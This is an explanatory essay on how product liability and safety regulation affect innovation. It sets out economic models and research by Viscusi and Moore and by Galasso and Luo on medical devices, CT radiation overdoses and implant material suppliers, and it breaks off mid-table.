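# Liability, Safety Regulation and Innovation: Whether Safer Products Become Better Products

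## What is claimed, and how liability could speed up or slow down innovation

Product liability is the legal duty of a maker or seller to compensate people harmed by a defective product. Under safety regulation, government agencies set requirements for products and penalise firms that ignore them. For some goods, such as high-risk medical devices, a firm also needs premarket approval, which is a regulator's permission to sell the product, based on evidence that it is safe. Both liability and regulation are meant to prevent injuries, but they also change what a firm can expect to earn from each design it might develop, and so influence which inventions reach the market.

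Economists, lawyers and executives have argued over how liability affects innovation since at least the 1980s, when liability costs in the United States jumped. *Punishing Robots* (2019), a review of the research by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, quotes the business scholar Michael Porter's 1990 judgment that American product liability was "so extreme and uncertain as to retard innovation". Legal scholars who share this view warn of a chilling effect, in which useful products or research are lost because firms fear lawsuits or regulation. The early evidence was thin. *Product Liability, Multidimensional R&D and Innovation* (Lin and Zhang, 2019) cites a 1988 survey in which more than a third of chief executives reported that product liability had a major effect on their business, though only a small share had abandoned a new product because of it. In 1991 Peter Huber and Robert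 Litan brought together experts on five industries, who relied mostly on surveys and case histories and did not come close to a consensus.

### The claim, an advocate and an opponent

People who reject Porter's verdict make either a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that safety rules do less damage than firms fear, because most of the predicted withdrawals and cancelled projects never happen or pass quickly. The strong claim is that legal pressure makes products better and innovation faster than they would otherwise be. Porter himself later made a strong claim about regulation, known as the Porter hypothesis, that well-designed rules prompt improvements that repay the cost of the rules.

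Evidence for the weak claim does little to support the strong one. A rule that prevents many injuries but delays a few products by a year would support the weak claim and count against the strong one. Supporting the strong claim requires evidence that firms invented or launched more than they would have without the rule, or that their products improved in ways buyers value. Evidence of greater safety is not enough, since a safer product can be worse in other respects. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, give the example of a motorcycle speed limiter, which prevents serious accidents but makes riding less enjoyable for some.

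The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, makes the strong claim about artificial intelligence. Its *Policy in Action* calls the common argument that society must choose between caution and innovation in AI "simply not true". The organisation's proposed legal framework would classify AI as a product, making developers responsible, as manufacturers are, for unsafe design and inadequate warnings. It would also set risk-management standards and give developers who meet them limited protection from liability. The organisation argues that companies now rush to market because they do not pay for the harm that haste causes. It argues that if they had to pay, they would test earlier and design more carefully, and customers would adopt their products more readily. It supports this by analogy with physical products and offers no measurement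 of innovation under liability.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative technologies are very often the ones the law shields from lawsuits. His examples include the COVID vaccine, SpaceX's rocket launches, cell phone towers, and internet communications and social media. The most important to him is software, where injured users find it hard to sue over an intangible good, courts have no settled standard of care for programmers, and developers disclaim responsibility in contracts that users must accept. Ball credits software with driving American growth for two decades and thinks lawsuits could halt its dynamism.

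The list is suggestive, but it contains only technologies that both had protection and succeeded. A test would also need protected technologies that stagnated and unprotected ones that flourished. Medicine fits Ball's argument poorly. The medical device industry is research-intensive, yet *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) reports that drug and device cases made up 55 percent of the federal product liability cases pending between 2015 and 2020. Legislators may also shield a technology from liability because it already looks valuable, in which case the innovation explains the protection.

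Ball concedes more than his list suggests. He writes that the advocates of liability have a point, and he is unsure how long AI developers should keep the protection he would defend for ordinary software. He considers compromises, including a regulator whose approval limits a developer's liability and a safe harbour from lawsuits for companies that follow industry best practice. Lawyers call this kind of protection a compliance defence, and the Center for Humane Technology's framework contains one too. The two sides are therefore closer on the remedy than on the diagnosis, although bills on AI liability have divided them over who should write the standards and how complete the protection should be.

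### Liability, regulation and insurance

Under ideal conditions, the law would not need to make firms pay for the harm their products cause. Geistfeld (1997) explains why in *Products Liability*. Let *p* be the unit cost of making a product, *s* the maker's spending on safety per unit, *r*(*s*) the probability of injury at that level of spending, and *L* the monetary value of the injury. The full price to the buyer is then *p* + *s* + *r*(*s*)*L*. Buyers who know all the risks choose the product with the lowest full price, so a competitive seller spends on safety until the last dollar cuts expected injury costs by one dollar. Safety spending is the same whether the buyer or the seller pays for the accident, because the seller has to minimise the same sum.

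The result fails when buyers cannot see the risk. If an unsafe design raises the chance of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, almost no customer will learn this from experience, so a firm that spends more on safety cannot recover the money through a higher price. The result also fails when buyers have full health insurance whose premiums do not depend on what they buy, because they have no reason to pay for a safer product. It fails again for bystanders, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes, because they had no part in the purchase.

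Liability corrects this after the event, through damages. Under negligence a firm pays only if it took too little care, while under strict liability it pays for harm from a defect however careful it was. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) explains that American courts typically apply strict liability to manufacturing defects, which affect stray units, as when a consumer found a mouse in a soft drink bottle. They mainly apply negligence to design defects, which affect every unit. The Ford Pinto's fuel tank, for example, could explode in a rear-end collision. A claimant usually proves a design defect by pointing to a safer design that was feasible. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a guide for judges, states the general rule that whoever sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) use this rule as their definition of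 strict liability. Even under strict liability, a firm does not pay for every accident involving its product, because someone must still show a defect.

Regulation acts mostly before harm occurs, by banning a product's sale or prescribing its design. Scholars disagree about whether courts or agencies judge products better. Hylton (2013) prefers courts because they respond to actual injuries, while agencies respond to breaches of their orders, which may not hurt anyone. In *Product and Occupational Liability* (1991), the economist Kip Viscusi argued that courts had become too ambitious in judging designs and that agencies were better suited to the task. For innovation, the choice involves a trade-off between certainty and flexibility. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo note that if a federal standard displaced state lawsuits, firms would know in advance what they must do, and firms generally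 invest more when uncertainty falls. But an agency that sets the standard while it still knows little about a fast-moving technology may lock in the wrong one.

Liability insurance replaces uncertain future damages with an annual premium. If insurers charge more for riskier designs, firms have a reason to choose safer ones before anyone gets hurt. Insurers have often failed to do this. Geistfeld reports a US Department of Commerce study which found that liability insurers in the 1970s rarely based prices on how dangerous the policyholder's products were. Insurance priced without regard to that danger protects a firm from damages but removes much of its incentive to prevent injuries.

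Premiums can also jump for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous a product is. Viscusi, in an article drawn from *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* (2012), points out that American accident rates had been falling for most of a century when liability costs surged in the mid-1980s. Insurers raised rates and in extreme cases refused cover. A firm whose premium doubles while its products grow safer learns nothing useful about design. The problem is worse for new technologies, because insurers have no accident record to base prices on.

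### A worked example

Suppose a design earns its maker $10m and causes $6m of expected harm. A redesign would cost $3m and cut the expected harm to $1m, a net gain to society of $2m. Whether the firm carries it out depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. The table gives the firm's profit in millions of dollars.

| Liability | Old design | Redesign | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 − 3 = 7 | Old design |
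| Full | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | Redesign |
| Firm pays a third of the damages | 10 − 2 = 8 | 7 − 0.33 = 6.67 | Old design |

The bottom row describes a common situation. Victims may not sue, or may be unable to prove what hurt them. The firm may also be judgment-proof, meaning that its assets are too small to cover the damages it could owe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less. Studies of medical devices provide evidence on how such firms behave. In this example, the firm redesigns only if it expects to pay more than 60 percent of the harm, the point at which both designs earn it $6.4m. Below that point, a lawsuit transfers money to some victims but does not change the design.

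Negligence gives the firm a slightly stronger incentive to redesign here. A court would find that a careful firm would spend $3m to avoid $5m of harm, so a firm that keeps the old design is liable for $6m. A firm that redesigns has taken enough care and owes nothing for the remaining $1m of harm. It is left with $7m, compared with $4m under the old design. The share of damages it must expect to pay for redesigning to be worthwhile falls to half.

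A new product with no safer version might bring the firm $5m in profit, give users $8m of benefit beyond the price they pay, and cause $6m of harm. Society would gain $7m, but a firm liable for all the harm would lose $1m and drop the product, because it collects only part of the benefit. It could make a profit by raising the price enough to capture a little over $1m of users' benefit, but imitators may compete the price down, or much of the benefit may go to people who don't buy the product. Under negligence, the firm could sell the product because it has neglected no worthwhile precaution, but the victims would bear the $6m of harm. A lawmaker who wants both the product and compensation for the injured needs another source of money, such as a public fund.

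All of this assumes that courts measure harm and care correctly. Viscusi doubts that they do for new products, and he tested this by asking a group of state court judges which of two contrast agents for medical scans a drug company should market. The old drug carried a known risk of death of 1 in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, but the true figure could lie anywhere between zero and 1 in 50,000. Although the new drug's expected risk was a third lower, 57 percent of the judges preferred to market the old one. In discussion they explained that a company attracts less blame for a familiar hazard than for a new one. A firm that expects courts to think this way has reason to keep selling the more dangerous drug.

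### Room for improvement

The two halves of the worked example pull in opposite directions, and a simple model shows what decides between them. In *Punishing Robots*, Galasso and Luo describe a firm that already sells one technology and considers developing another. The existing technology earns *B* and injures someone with probability *R*; the new one would earn *b* and injure with probability *r*. Each injury costs the firm *H* in expected damages, legal expense and lost reputation. The profit from the existing technology is therefore *B* − *RH*, and from the new one *b* − *rH*. If the firm puts in effort *x*, it succeeds with probability *x* and spends *x*²/2 on research. Its best choice is to set *x* equal to the gain in profit from success:

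*x* = (*b* − *B*) + (*R* − *r*)*H*

When *H* rises, firms put more effort into developing any technology safer than the existing one (*r* below *R*) and less into any riskier one. In this model, liability always changes the direction of innovation, or the kind of technology firms develop. Its effect on the rate of innovation, or how much they develop in total, depends on which group of projects is larger.

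In an invented example, each new project would add 0.1 to profit before liability, so without liability the firm puts effort 0.1 into each. If the existing product is dangerous (*R* = 0.6) and two candidate projects have injury probabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, setting *H* at 0.5 raises effort on the safer project to 0.25 and cuts effort on the riskier one to zero. Total effort rises from 0.2 to 0.25. If the existing product is fairly safe (*R* = 0.2) and the candidates have injury probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the same liability raises effort on the safer project only to 0.15, because little danger remains to remove. Effort on the riskier project again falls to zero, so total effort falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

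In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo state the condition in general terms for a rise in the risk that customers perceive, which affects demand in much the same way as liability. Total innovation is likely to rise when existing products are far less safe than the "maximum safety level allowed by science", because firms then have many risk-mitigating technologies to pursue. These are inventions that make an accident less likely or less severe, such as seatbelts and airbags. When products are already close to that level, the riskier projects that firms abandon outweigh the safety work that they add.

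*Tort Reform and Innovation*, an earlier paper by Galasso and Luo (2016), proves a formal version of this claim for doctors who choose between medical technologies under the threat of malpractice suits. On a risk scale from 0 to 1, cutting liability always reduces innovation if the standard technology's risk is above one half. Below one half, the effect can go either way. The proof assumes that ideas for new technologies are spread evenly over the scale, so a risk above one half means that most new ideas are safer than the product in use. The exact threshold depends on that assumption and shouldn't be expected to hold in real industries. There is also no direct measure of how far today's products are from the safest possible ones, which makes it tempting to decide after the fact that an industry had room to improve. The condition is most useful where engineers can identify in advance safety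 techniques that work but that firms have not used.

Safety work and other improvements may compete for the same engineers or may help each other. Lin and Zhang model a monopolist that chooses how novel and how safe to make a product. In their model, more liability always raises safety, and it affects novelty in two ways. Buyers pay more for a safer product, which makes extra novelty more profitable. But safety work can also make novelty costlier, and if that effect is strong enough, novelty falls. Consumers can then be worse off under the stricter rule, because they lose more from the reduced novelty than they gain from the added safety. The strong claim therefore also requires that safety work not seriously hinder the other improvements customers want.

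### What Viscusi and Moore found

For many years almost all the statistical evidence came from one article, Viscusi and Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993). Using data on large American manufacturing firms in many industries between 1980 and 1984, Viscusi and Moore compared firms' expected liability costs, measured by insurance, with their R&D intensity, which is R&D spending relative to firm size. At low and moderate liability costs, firms that faced higher costs did more research. At the sample mean, liability raised R&D intensity by 15 percent, so a firm that would otherwise spend 2 percent of its sales on research would spend 2.3 percent. At very high liability costs, the relationship reversed.

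The link was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore attribute this to the growing weight that courts gave to design defects. Better manufacturing can prevent suits over individual faulty units, but a firm that fears suits over a product's design has to improve the design. The result fits the worked example, in which moderate pressure leads a firm to redesign its product and heavy pressure leads it to stop selling a product that has no safer version.

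The study is weaker as evidence that liability caused the research. Its cross-sectional data compare different firms over one short period and do not follow the same firms through a change in the law. Firms with complicated products may spend heavily on research and also attract more lawsuits, with neither causing the other. Research could also increase liability, if new products attract lawsuits. Viscusi reports that, in related work, he and Moore found higher liability costs relative to sales in industries with rapid technological change or many patents, which he attributes to courts' dislike of novelty. He wrote in 2012 that "sorting out causality remains difficult".

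The sample also consists of large firms, which can pay damages, and it covers the years before the liability crisis of the mid-1980s. The study did not measure whether the extra research made products safer. Viscusi later interpreted his own results much more pessimistically than the 15 percent figure alone would suggest. He stressed the reversal at high costs and added that, even at moderate costs, customers might not value the resulting safety enough to pay for it.

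Later researchers therefore looked for events that changed the legal pressure on some firms but not others. Their usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares how an affected group changed with how a similar, unaffected group changed over the same years. This removes fixed differences between the groups and any trend they share, but it assumes that the groups would have changed in parallel without the event.

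### Patents, spending and launches

The answer also depends on how researchers measure innovation. R&D spending measures effort, but it can rise either because firms are inventing more or because each invention needs more testing, and the total does not show which. In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo prefer patents to device approvals because a patent's application date and inventor's address better show when and where an idea arose. However, firms do not patent everything, and many patents never lead to a product. Patents also differ widely in value, which researchers estimate by counting how often later patents cite them. Product launches come closest to measuring what users receive, but a launch may be a minor variation on an old model, and firms time launches for legal as well as technical reasons.

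Lawsuits can affect product launches, patenting and safety differently within a single industry, so a study's conclusion can depend on which of these it measures. In their 2024 paper, Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Mass lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. While one was running, the firms it targeted became about 40 percent less likely to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration to market a new product in the category under litigation, but their patenting did not slow. Launches recovered soon after the litigation ended, and the devices introduced during and after it were safer than earlier ones.

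Firms may delay improvements during litigation partly for tactical reasons. Plaintiffs' lawyers can present a changed design as evidence that the original was defective, so a defendant may develop a better version, patent it and hold it back until the case closes. Lawsuits also take up managers' time and money, and a firm may wait to learn what standard will emerge before it commits to a design. Patients lose out from the delay even when the firm doesn't abandon the invention.

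Counts of patents and product launches also miss the withdrawal of existing products. Withdrawing a useful product doesn't lower a firm's patent count, and its research budget may even rise as it looks for a replacement. These measures also miss price increases. Hylton notes that consumers bear at least part of the cost of litigation, so a product can stay on sale, with its maker's patents and launches unchanged, while fewer people can afford it.

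## Medical equipment: malpractice law, radiation accidents and mass lawsuits

Most large studies of liability and innovation since Viscusi and Moore's have looked at a single industry, medical devices. The industry suits the question because patients often sue over devices, manufacturers patent their inventions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records applications to sell new devices, so researchers can compare the timing of lawsuits, inventions and launches. Galasso and Luo have studied the industry under three kinds of pressure: malpractice law that threatens doctors, public fear of radiation, and mass lawsuits against manufacturers.

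### Caps on malpractice damages

American courts can award malpractice victims money for pain and suffering on top of their medical bills and lost wages. Many states have capped this part of the award. Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) found that these caps were associated with less innovation. Supporters had argued that caps would help innovation because doctors with less to fear from lawsuits would be readier to try new equipment.

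Galasso and Luo counted the medical-instrument patents that inventors in each state applied for each year from 1985 to 2005. Over that period, 25 states changed whether they capped malpractice damages. Sixteen introduced a cap, and the other nine switched more than once. After allowing for fixed differences between states and for national trends, Galasso and Luo found that patenting was about 14 percent lower while a cap was in force. That is about four fewer patents a year for a state with 28, the median in years without a cap.

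Caps on malpractice damages reduce the reward for inventing safer medical equipment because they weaken doctors' demand for it. Insurance covers the damages in a malpractice case, but not the time, stress and lost reputation. The average American doctor spends about 11 percent of a forty-year career with an unresolved claim. Doctors who fear a claim will pay extra for equipment that makes a bad outcome less likely, such as a device that positions a patient so that a breathing tube goes in quickly. Earlier research found that caps cut the number of cases per 1,000 doctors by 10 to 15 percent, so doctors have less reason to buy such equipment.

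In Galasso and Luo's model, a surgeon values an instrument at its benefit to patients minus the product of the risk of a bad outcome and the surgeon's loss if one occurs.

| Instrument | Benefit | Risk | Value if a bad outcome costs 0.5 | Value if a cap cuts the cost to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Safer | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Riskier but more effective | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

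The cap leads the surgeon to buy the riskier instrument instead of the safer one. A cap therefore shrinks the market for safer inventions and enlarges it for riskier ones. The 14 percent fall suggests that medical instruments, on average, still had enough room for safety improvement that the loss outweighed the gain.

The pattern across specialties supports this account. In surgery and orthopaedics, where about a fifth of doctors face a claim each year, patenting fell by about 17 percent under a cap. It did not change significantly in dentistry and optics, where fewer than 3 percent face one, or in non-medical measuring instruments, which malpractice law should not affect.

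Galasso and Luo also examined separately the six cap-adopting states with the most earlier medical patents, including Michigan and Colorado. They compared each state with a weighted mix of states that never had a cap and had a similar earlier patenting trend. After adopting a cap, the six states had 22 to 52 fewer patents a year than their comparison mixes, but the gap became substantial only after five or six years. The effect was close to zero in the ten smaller states. Texas and Ohio abolished their caps during the period and gained 48 and 63 patents a year, respectively, relative to the comparison.

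Almost all of the fall occurred among inventors in the state that passed the cap. This is harder to explain, because device makers sell nationwide and a cap in one state should reduce the sales of inventors everywhere. Part of the explanation is that doctors invent equipment themselves. Between 1990 and 1996, 19 percent of medical device patents listed a practising physician as an inventor. The estimated fall in these patents was about twice that in the others, and only the fall in physicians' patents was statistically significant. The 14 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a nationwide cap.

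The effect also may not have come entirely through doctors. Most of the caps applied to all injury lawsuits, including suits against manufacturers. Galasso and Luo argue that a 1976 federal law already protected device makers from state claims, so the caps could affect only their customers' liability. But in their later paper on mass lawsuits, they explain that the extent of this protection was unclear until a 2008 Supreme Court ruling limited it to devices with premarket approval. Some of the fall in patenting may therefore reflect manufacturers' own reduced liability, though in either case less liability went with less patenting.

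The lost patents were mostly of middling importance. Galasso and Luo sorted patents into fifths by how often later patents cited them, and found significant falls in the middle three fifths but not in the lowest or highest. They also found no significant change in applications for premarket approval. The study supports the claim that liability can raise the amount of invention. It does not show that patients were worse off without the lost devices, since doctors may have wanted some of them mainly as protection against lawsuits.

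### The CT overdoses

The caps changed the law but not the equipment. In October 2009, the public became afraid of CT scanners, though the law had not changed.

A CT scanner combines X-ray images taken from many angles into detailed cross-sections of the body. It uses far more radiation than an ordinary X-ray, about 350 times as much for a chest scan, according to the FDA. On 8 October 2009 the agency warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The error began a year earlier, when the hospital reconfigured a scanner to show blood flow more clearly. The *New York Times* then published more than 20 articles on medical radiation over two years.

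By October 2010 the FDA knew of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the manufacturers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules, because their scanners would not have caused overdoses if hospitals had followed the specifications. A bill in Congress to require certification for people who operate imaging machines never became law. More patients came to believe that CT scans raise the lifetime risk of cancer, from 3 percent in a 2002 survey to 25 percent in a 2010 survey.

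In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo used this scare to study what firms invent when their customers start to care more about safety. They examined US patents on radiation diagnostic equipment from 2005 to 2015, which fall into 140 technical classes. Eight are safety classes, covering shielding, exposure control and fault detection, and the other 132 cover the remaining features of the same machines. If the safety classes had followed the trend in the others, each would have received about 1.63 patent applications a year from 2010 on. Each received 1.78 more, a rise of about 110 percent.

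Comparing features of the same machines controls for anything that affected the whole market for them, but it can exaggerate the result. If firms moved engineers from image quality to dose control, patents in the comparison classes would fall and the rise in safety patents would look larger than it was. Galasso and Luo therefore tried other comparison groups. The rise was between 56 and 87 percent relative to medical implants and to diagnostic equipment that uses no X-rays, such as ultrasound. It was 36 percent when they excluded every company that patented both implants and radiation safety, which removed more than half of the safety patents. The rise appears in every comparison, but its size depends heavily on the group chosen.

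Applications to sell new radiation diagnostic devices also rose afterward, by about 30 percent relative to other devices. Most of the increase came from devices whose application summaries mentioned dose.

Many of the new safety features were modest additions to existing scanners. Manufacturers added dose displays, alerts for settings above a threshold, standard software for recording doses, and redesigned instructions for certain scans. The industry's trade association wrote several of these features into new standards. Galasso and Luo call these features low-hanging fruit because they required little research.

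The other innovation was iterative reconstruction, a different way of turning X-ray data into an image. For 30 years scanners had used filtered back projection, which converts the data directly into an image. It is fast, but a clear image needs a high dose. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step, and it can cut the dose by up to 90 percent. Engineers had known of the method since the 1970s but had set it aside because it took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for filtered back projection.

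By 2009 faster computers had narrowed the gap, but scanners using the new method were still slower. Their images looked over-smoothed and artificial, and were poor for some clinical purposes. By one estimate, radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them, and manufacturers needed several versions to reduce the drawbacks. Hospitals were willing to accept these drawbacks only after the overdoses. One industry insider told Galasso and Luo that doctors had previously asked above all to "see more stuff", and dose was a secondary concern. After the overdoses, a Minnesota clinic advertised that its scanner gave patients the lowest possible dose.

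CT scanners thus became safer but, at first, worse in other respects. Buyers accepted this because they had come to value safety more, which manufacturers cannot count on for every safety feature. Galasso and Luo (2023) point out in *Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and in how well they protect a firm against lawsuits.

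The FDA also put some pressure on manufacturers by taking longer to approve radiation devices from late 2009 and sending them a list of suggested improvements. The list covered alerts, settings and training, but not a new method of image reconstruction. Regulation may explain how quickly the simpler features spread, but it is a weak explanation for the more ambitious change in reconstruction.

Liability is harder to rule out. The rules did not change, but a hospital that fears an overdose also fears the lawsuit that may follow, and the model in Galasso and Luo's paper combines both in a single term. The study is good evidence that frightened customers can lead manufacturers to develop safer technology without any new law, though it cannot separate fear of cancer from fear of being sued.

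The scare also changed how doctors used the machines. Among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, the number of high-radiation scans fell by about 20 percent relative to other imaging. Hospitals became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. Galasso and Luo did not measure how many of the scans doctors stopped ordering would have helped the patient. If some would have found a disease in time, the patent and product counts leave out part of the harm the scare caused.

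Large manufacturers were best able to respond. In the version of their paper published in 2021, Galasso and Luo report that large and small firms increased their patenting to a similar degree, but that large firms launched more new products and did more with iterative reconstruction. Although the accidents involved GE's scanners, GE and Siemens were the first to bring the method to market, in 2010.

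### Mass lawsuits against manufacturers

Unlike these two studies, Galasso and Luo's 2024 working paper followed firms while patients were suing them. It covers 45 leading device makers, and a version appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics* in 2026. The working paper examines multidistrict litigation, a federal procedure that gathers similar cases from many courts before one judge for the stages before trial. About 96 percent of the individual cases are settled or dismissed during those stages. Galasso and Luo identified 37 of these proceedings against 16 of the firms, containing 215,483 cases in all. For each firm, product category and year, they recorded whether the firm applied to the FDA to sell a new device.

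In categories that drew a mass lawsuit, a firm had a 37 percent chance of applying in any year without active litigation. During a lawsuit the chance fell by about 15 percentage points, to 22 percent, a decline of roughly 40 percent. Over a typical seven-year case, a firm would therefore apply in about one and a half years instead of two and a half, missing roughly one round of new products per category.

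The effect was narrow. Lawsuits involved only 28 of 2,089 product categories, and the sued firms did not slow down in closely related ones. They launched slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty, which suggests that they moved staff and money away from the disputed category. Firms that sold in the disputed category but were not sued also slowed, by about 6 percentage points a year. All 45 firms are leading companies with many products. A small company with a single device has no other products to move its resources to, and the study provides no evidence on how it would cope.

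Devices that injure many patients are more likely to attract lawsuits, but they may also lose sales, and their makers may drop plans for a successor, even if nobody sues. The estimate hardly changed when Galasso and Luo controlled for product recalls and the number of reported injuries and malfunctions. It shrank to about 10 percentage points and became less certain when they compared only very similar devices within the same firm and year.

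Galasso and Luo also addressed the problem using a little-known FDA filing system. The agency normally puts reports of injuries and malfunctions into a public database, which plaintiffs' lawyers search for possible cases. Between 1999 and 2019, it let manufacturers of about 100 types of device instead send summary reports that never appeared in the database. The system had collected 5.8 million reports when Kaiser Health News revealed it in 2019. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made a mass lawsuit more likely, but hidden ones did not.

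Two firms whose devices failed equally often could therefore face different legal risks, depending on where their reports went. If launches fell more at the firm whose reports were public, the cause was probably the lawsuits and not the failures. Because firms chose whether to use the hidden system, Galasso and Luo repeated the test using only whether a firm was likely to have heard of the system from the FDA in the late 1990s. Lawsuits reduced launches in both versions, and also in a test based on the 2008 Supreme Court ruling. But the estimates from all these tests are impossibly large, implying that a lawsuit cuts the yearly chance of an application by more than 100 percentage points. They are evidence for the direction of the effect, but its size has to be judged from the simpler comparisons.

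The same reports provide part of the evidence that later devices were safer. Devices that a firm introduced during a lawsuit drew fewer reports than its earlier devices in the category, and those introduced afterwards drew fewer still. The share of reports that involved injury or death also fell, by 21 percentage points for devices introduced during a lawsuit and by 47 points for those introduced afterwards. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients received each device, so the fall in the number of reports could partly reflect lower use. The share of serious reports is less sensitive to use, but it could fall without any improvement in safety if doctors stopped giving the devices to their sickest patients.

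As a separate check, Galasso and Luo searched 114,000 device patents for words such as "safe", "reliable" or "failure" in the title or abstract, and classed 6.6 percent of them as safety-related. During a lawsuit, the safety-related share of a firm's patents in the affected fields rose by 1.7 percentage points, and fell back afterwards. The firm's total patenting in those fields also rose, although FDA product categories match patent classes only roughly.

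### Suppression or deterrence

The timing of the slowdown suggests that its length depends more on the legal process than on engineering. Launches fell quickly and stayed down by about the same amount until the lawsuit ended, whether the case was short or long, then returned to normal from about the second year afterward. If firms had only needed time to design something safer, launches should have picked up during the longer cases. In most of Galasso and Luo's estimates, launches did not rise above their old level after the lawsuit, so firms did not clearly make up for the products they had held back.

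The slowdown is arguably a form of deterrence. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, Galasso and Luo argue that the law cannot discourage defective products without some harm to the firms it sues. The main benefit should also come before any lawsuit, when firms choose safer designs to avoid being sued, and a study of firms already in court does not measure this. The malpractice study and Viscusi and Moore's insurance data come closer to measuring it, and both link greater liability exposure to more research or patenting. Some of the missing launches may also have been no loss. Most new devices reach the American market through a clearance process that requires only evidence of similarity to a device already on sale, so a sued firm might otherwise have launched a device similar to the one that injured people.

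Even so, delay is a poorly aimed penalty. Damages compensate the people a firm injured, while a delayed product reduces the firm's sales and gives the injured nothing. Delay also penalizes firms that did nothing wrong. Courts found for the manufacturer in about a fifth of the mass lawsuits, yet launches fell only slightly less in those cases, and the difference was not statistically significant. Competitors that nobody had sued also launched less. A penalty that falls on careful and careless firms alike gives neither much reason to take more care. On this evidence, the threat of damages deters, while most of the seven-year slowdown is a side effect of slow courts and of rules that can let plaintiffs use an improved design as evidence against its maker.

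Shorter cases would reduce the side effect without reducing the damages. Galasso and Luo point to a proposal for fixed time limits on multidistrict proceedings. States also differ on whether plaintiffs may use a later redesign as evidence, and barring such evidence in every state would give firms less reason to delay redesigns.

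## Medical implants: when material suppliers stopped selling

The firms that launched fewer products during mass lawsuits had designed the devices at issue. In the early 1990s, American patients also sued companies that had only supplied raw materials, and many of those companies stopped selling to implant makers.

### From a jaw implant to a shortage of polymers

Vitek, a Houston company, made an implant for the temporomandibular joint, which connects the jaw to the skull. The implant combined Teflon with a porous form of the same polymer. In 1983 the FDA allowed Vitek to sell it. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports that expert panels had first reviewed scientific reports and clinical trials. DrBicuspid's article for dentists, *Woman's 35 years of pain and the dark history of a TMJ implant*, describes a much lighter check. Vitek told the agency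 that its product was substantially equivalent to the silicone sheeting already used in jaws, and it had done no animal or biomechanical studies. According to the medical review *Knee orthopedics as a template for the temporomandibular joint*, similar Teflon-based hip replacements had already broken into fragments.

Surgeons liked the implant at first, but several years later they found that it was breaking up and that the bone around it was wasting away. Vitek lost its first lawsuit in 1989. In January 1990 the FDA told the company to warn surgeons against implanting any more, and in June Vitek filed for bankruptcy. It had made as many as 30,000 implants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Orders Recall of Jaw Implants* (1991). Vitek's founder later argued, in a paper for the Cato Institute, that lawyers, regulators and the press had ruined the maker of a safe product.

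Vitek could no longer pay damages, so 1,605 patients and spouses brought 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40m. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of Teflon, so supplying 30,000 implants would have brought in about $1,500. DuPont would have needed to charge over $1,300 per implant to cover its legal costs. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998), a report on a bill to protect suppliers, gives smaller figures of under $100 for the Teflon and several million dollars for legal costs, but in both accounts the legal costs were thousands of times the sales.

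DuPont had expected the law to protect it, because courts generally hold that a company selling a sound, general-purpose material is not responsible for what another firm builds from it. Since the 1950s, DuPont had told device makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they must rely on their own medical judgment. Courts upheld the rule, but DuPont still had to pay to defend itself. Meanwhile, patients with silicone breast implants were suing Dow Corning, its parent companies and other silicone suppliers. Dow Corning, a leading implant manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1995.

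Dow Chemical and Dow Corning stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992. In January 1993 DuPont wrote to its customers about the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers, and gave those making permanent implants about a year to find other sources. A survey for the device industry's trade association, published in 1995, found that about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the rest wanted customers to cover any legal losses and prove that they had the insurance to do so. Device companies told Congress that they were stockpiling materials and diverting money from new products to keep existing ones in production. Paul Citron, then a vice president of the device maker Medtronic, said in 1994 that some established manufacturers were also refusing to supply computer chips for implants.

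### Why a supplier leaves

Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawals with a model of a supplier that sells one material to implant makers and to a much larger group of other industries. Each implant maker must spend a fixed sum to develop a device, and the makers differ in what the material is worth to them after that expense, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the supplier expects a liability cost of *l*, including legal fees, on each unit sold for implants, its most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. Only makers who value the material above that price buy it and develop a device.

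The table shows three cases under the assumption that the other industries are 20,000 times as large as the implant market. This ratio matches an estimate that polymer suppliers earned 0.005 percent as much from implants as they did elsewhere.

| Liability cost per unit | Price to implant makers | Implant makers that develop a device | Supplier's profit from implants | Supplier's profit elsewhere |
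|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.06 | 5,000 |
| 1 or more | No sale | None | 0 | 5,000 |

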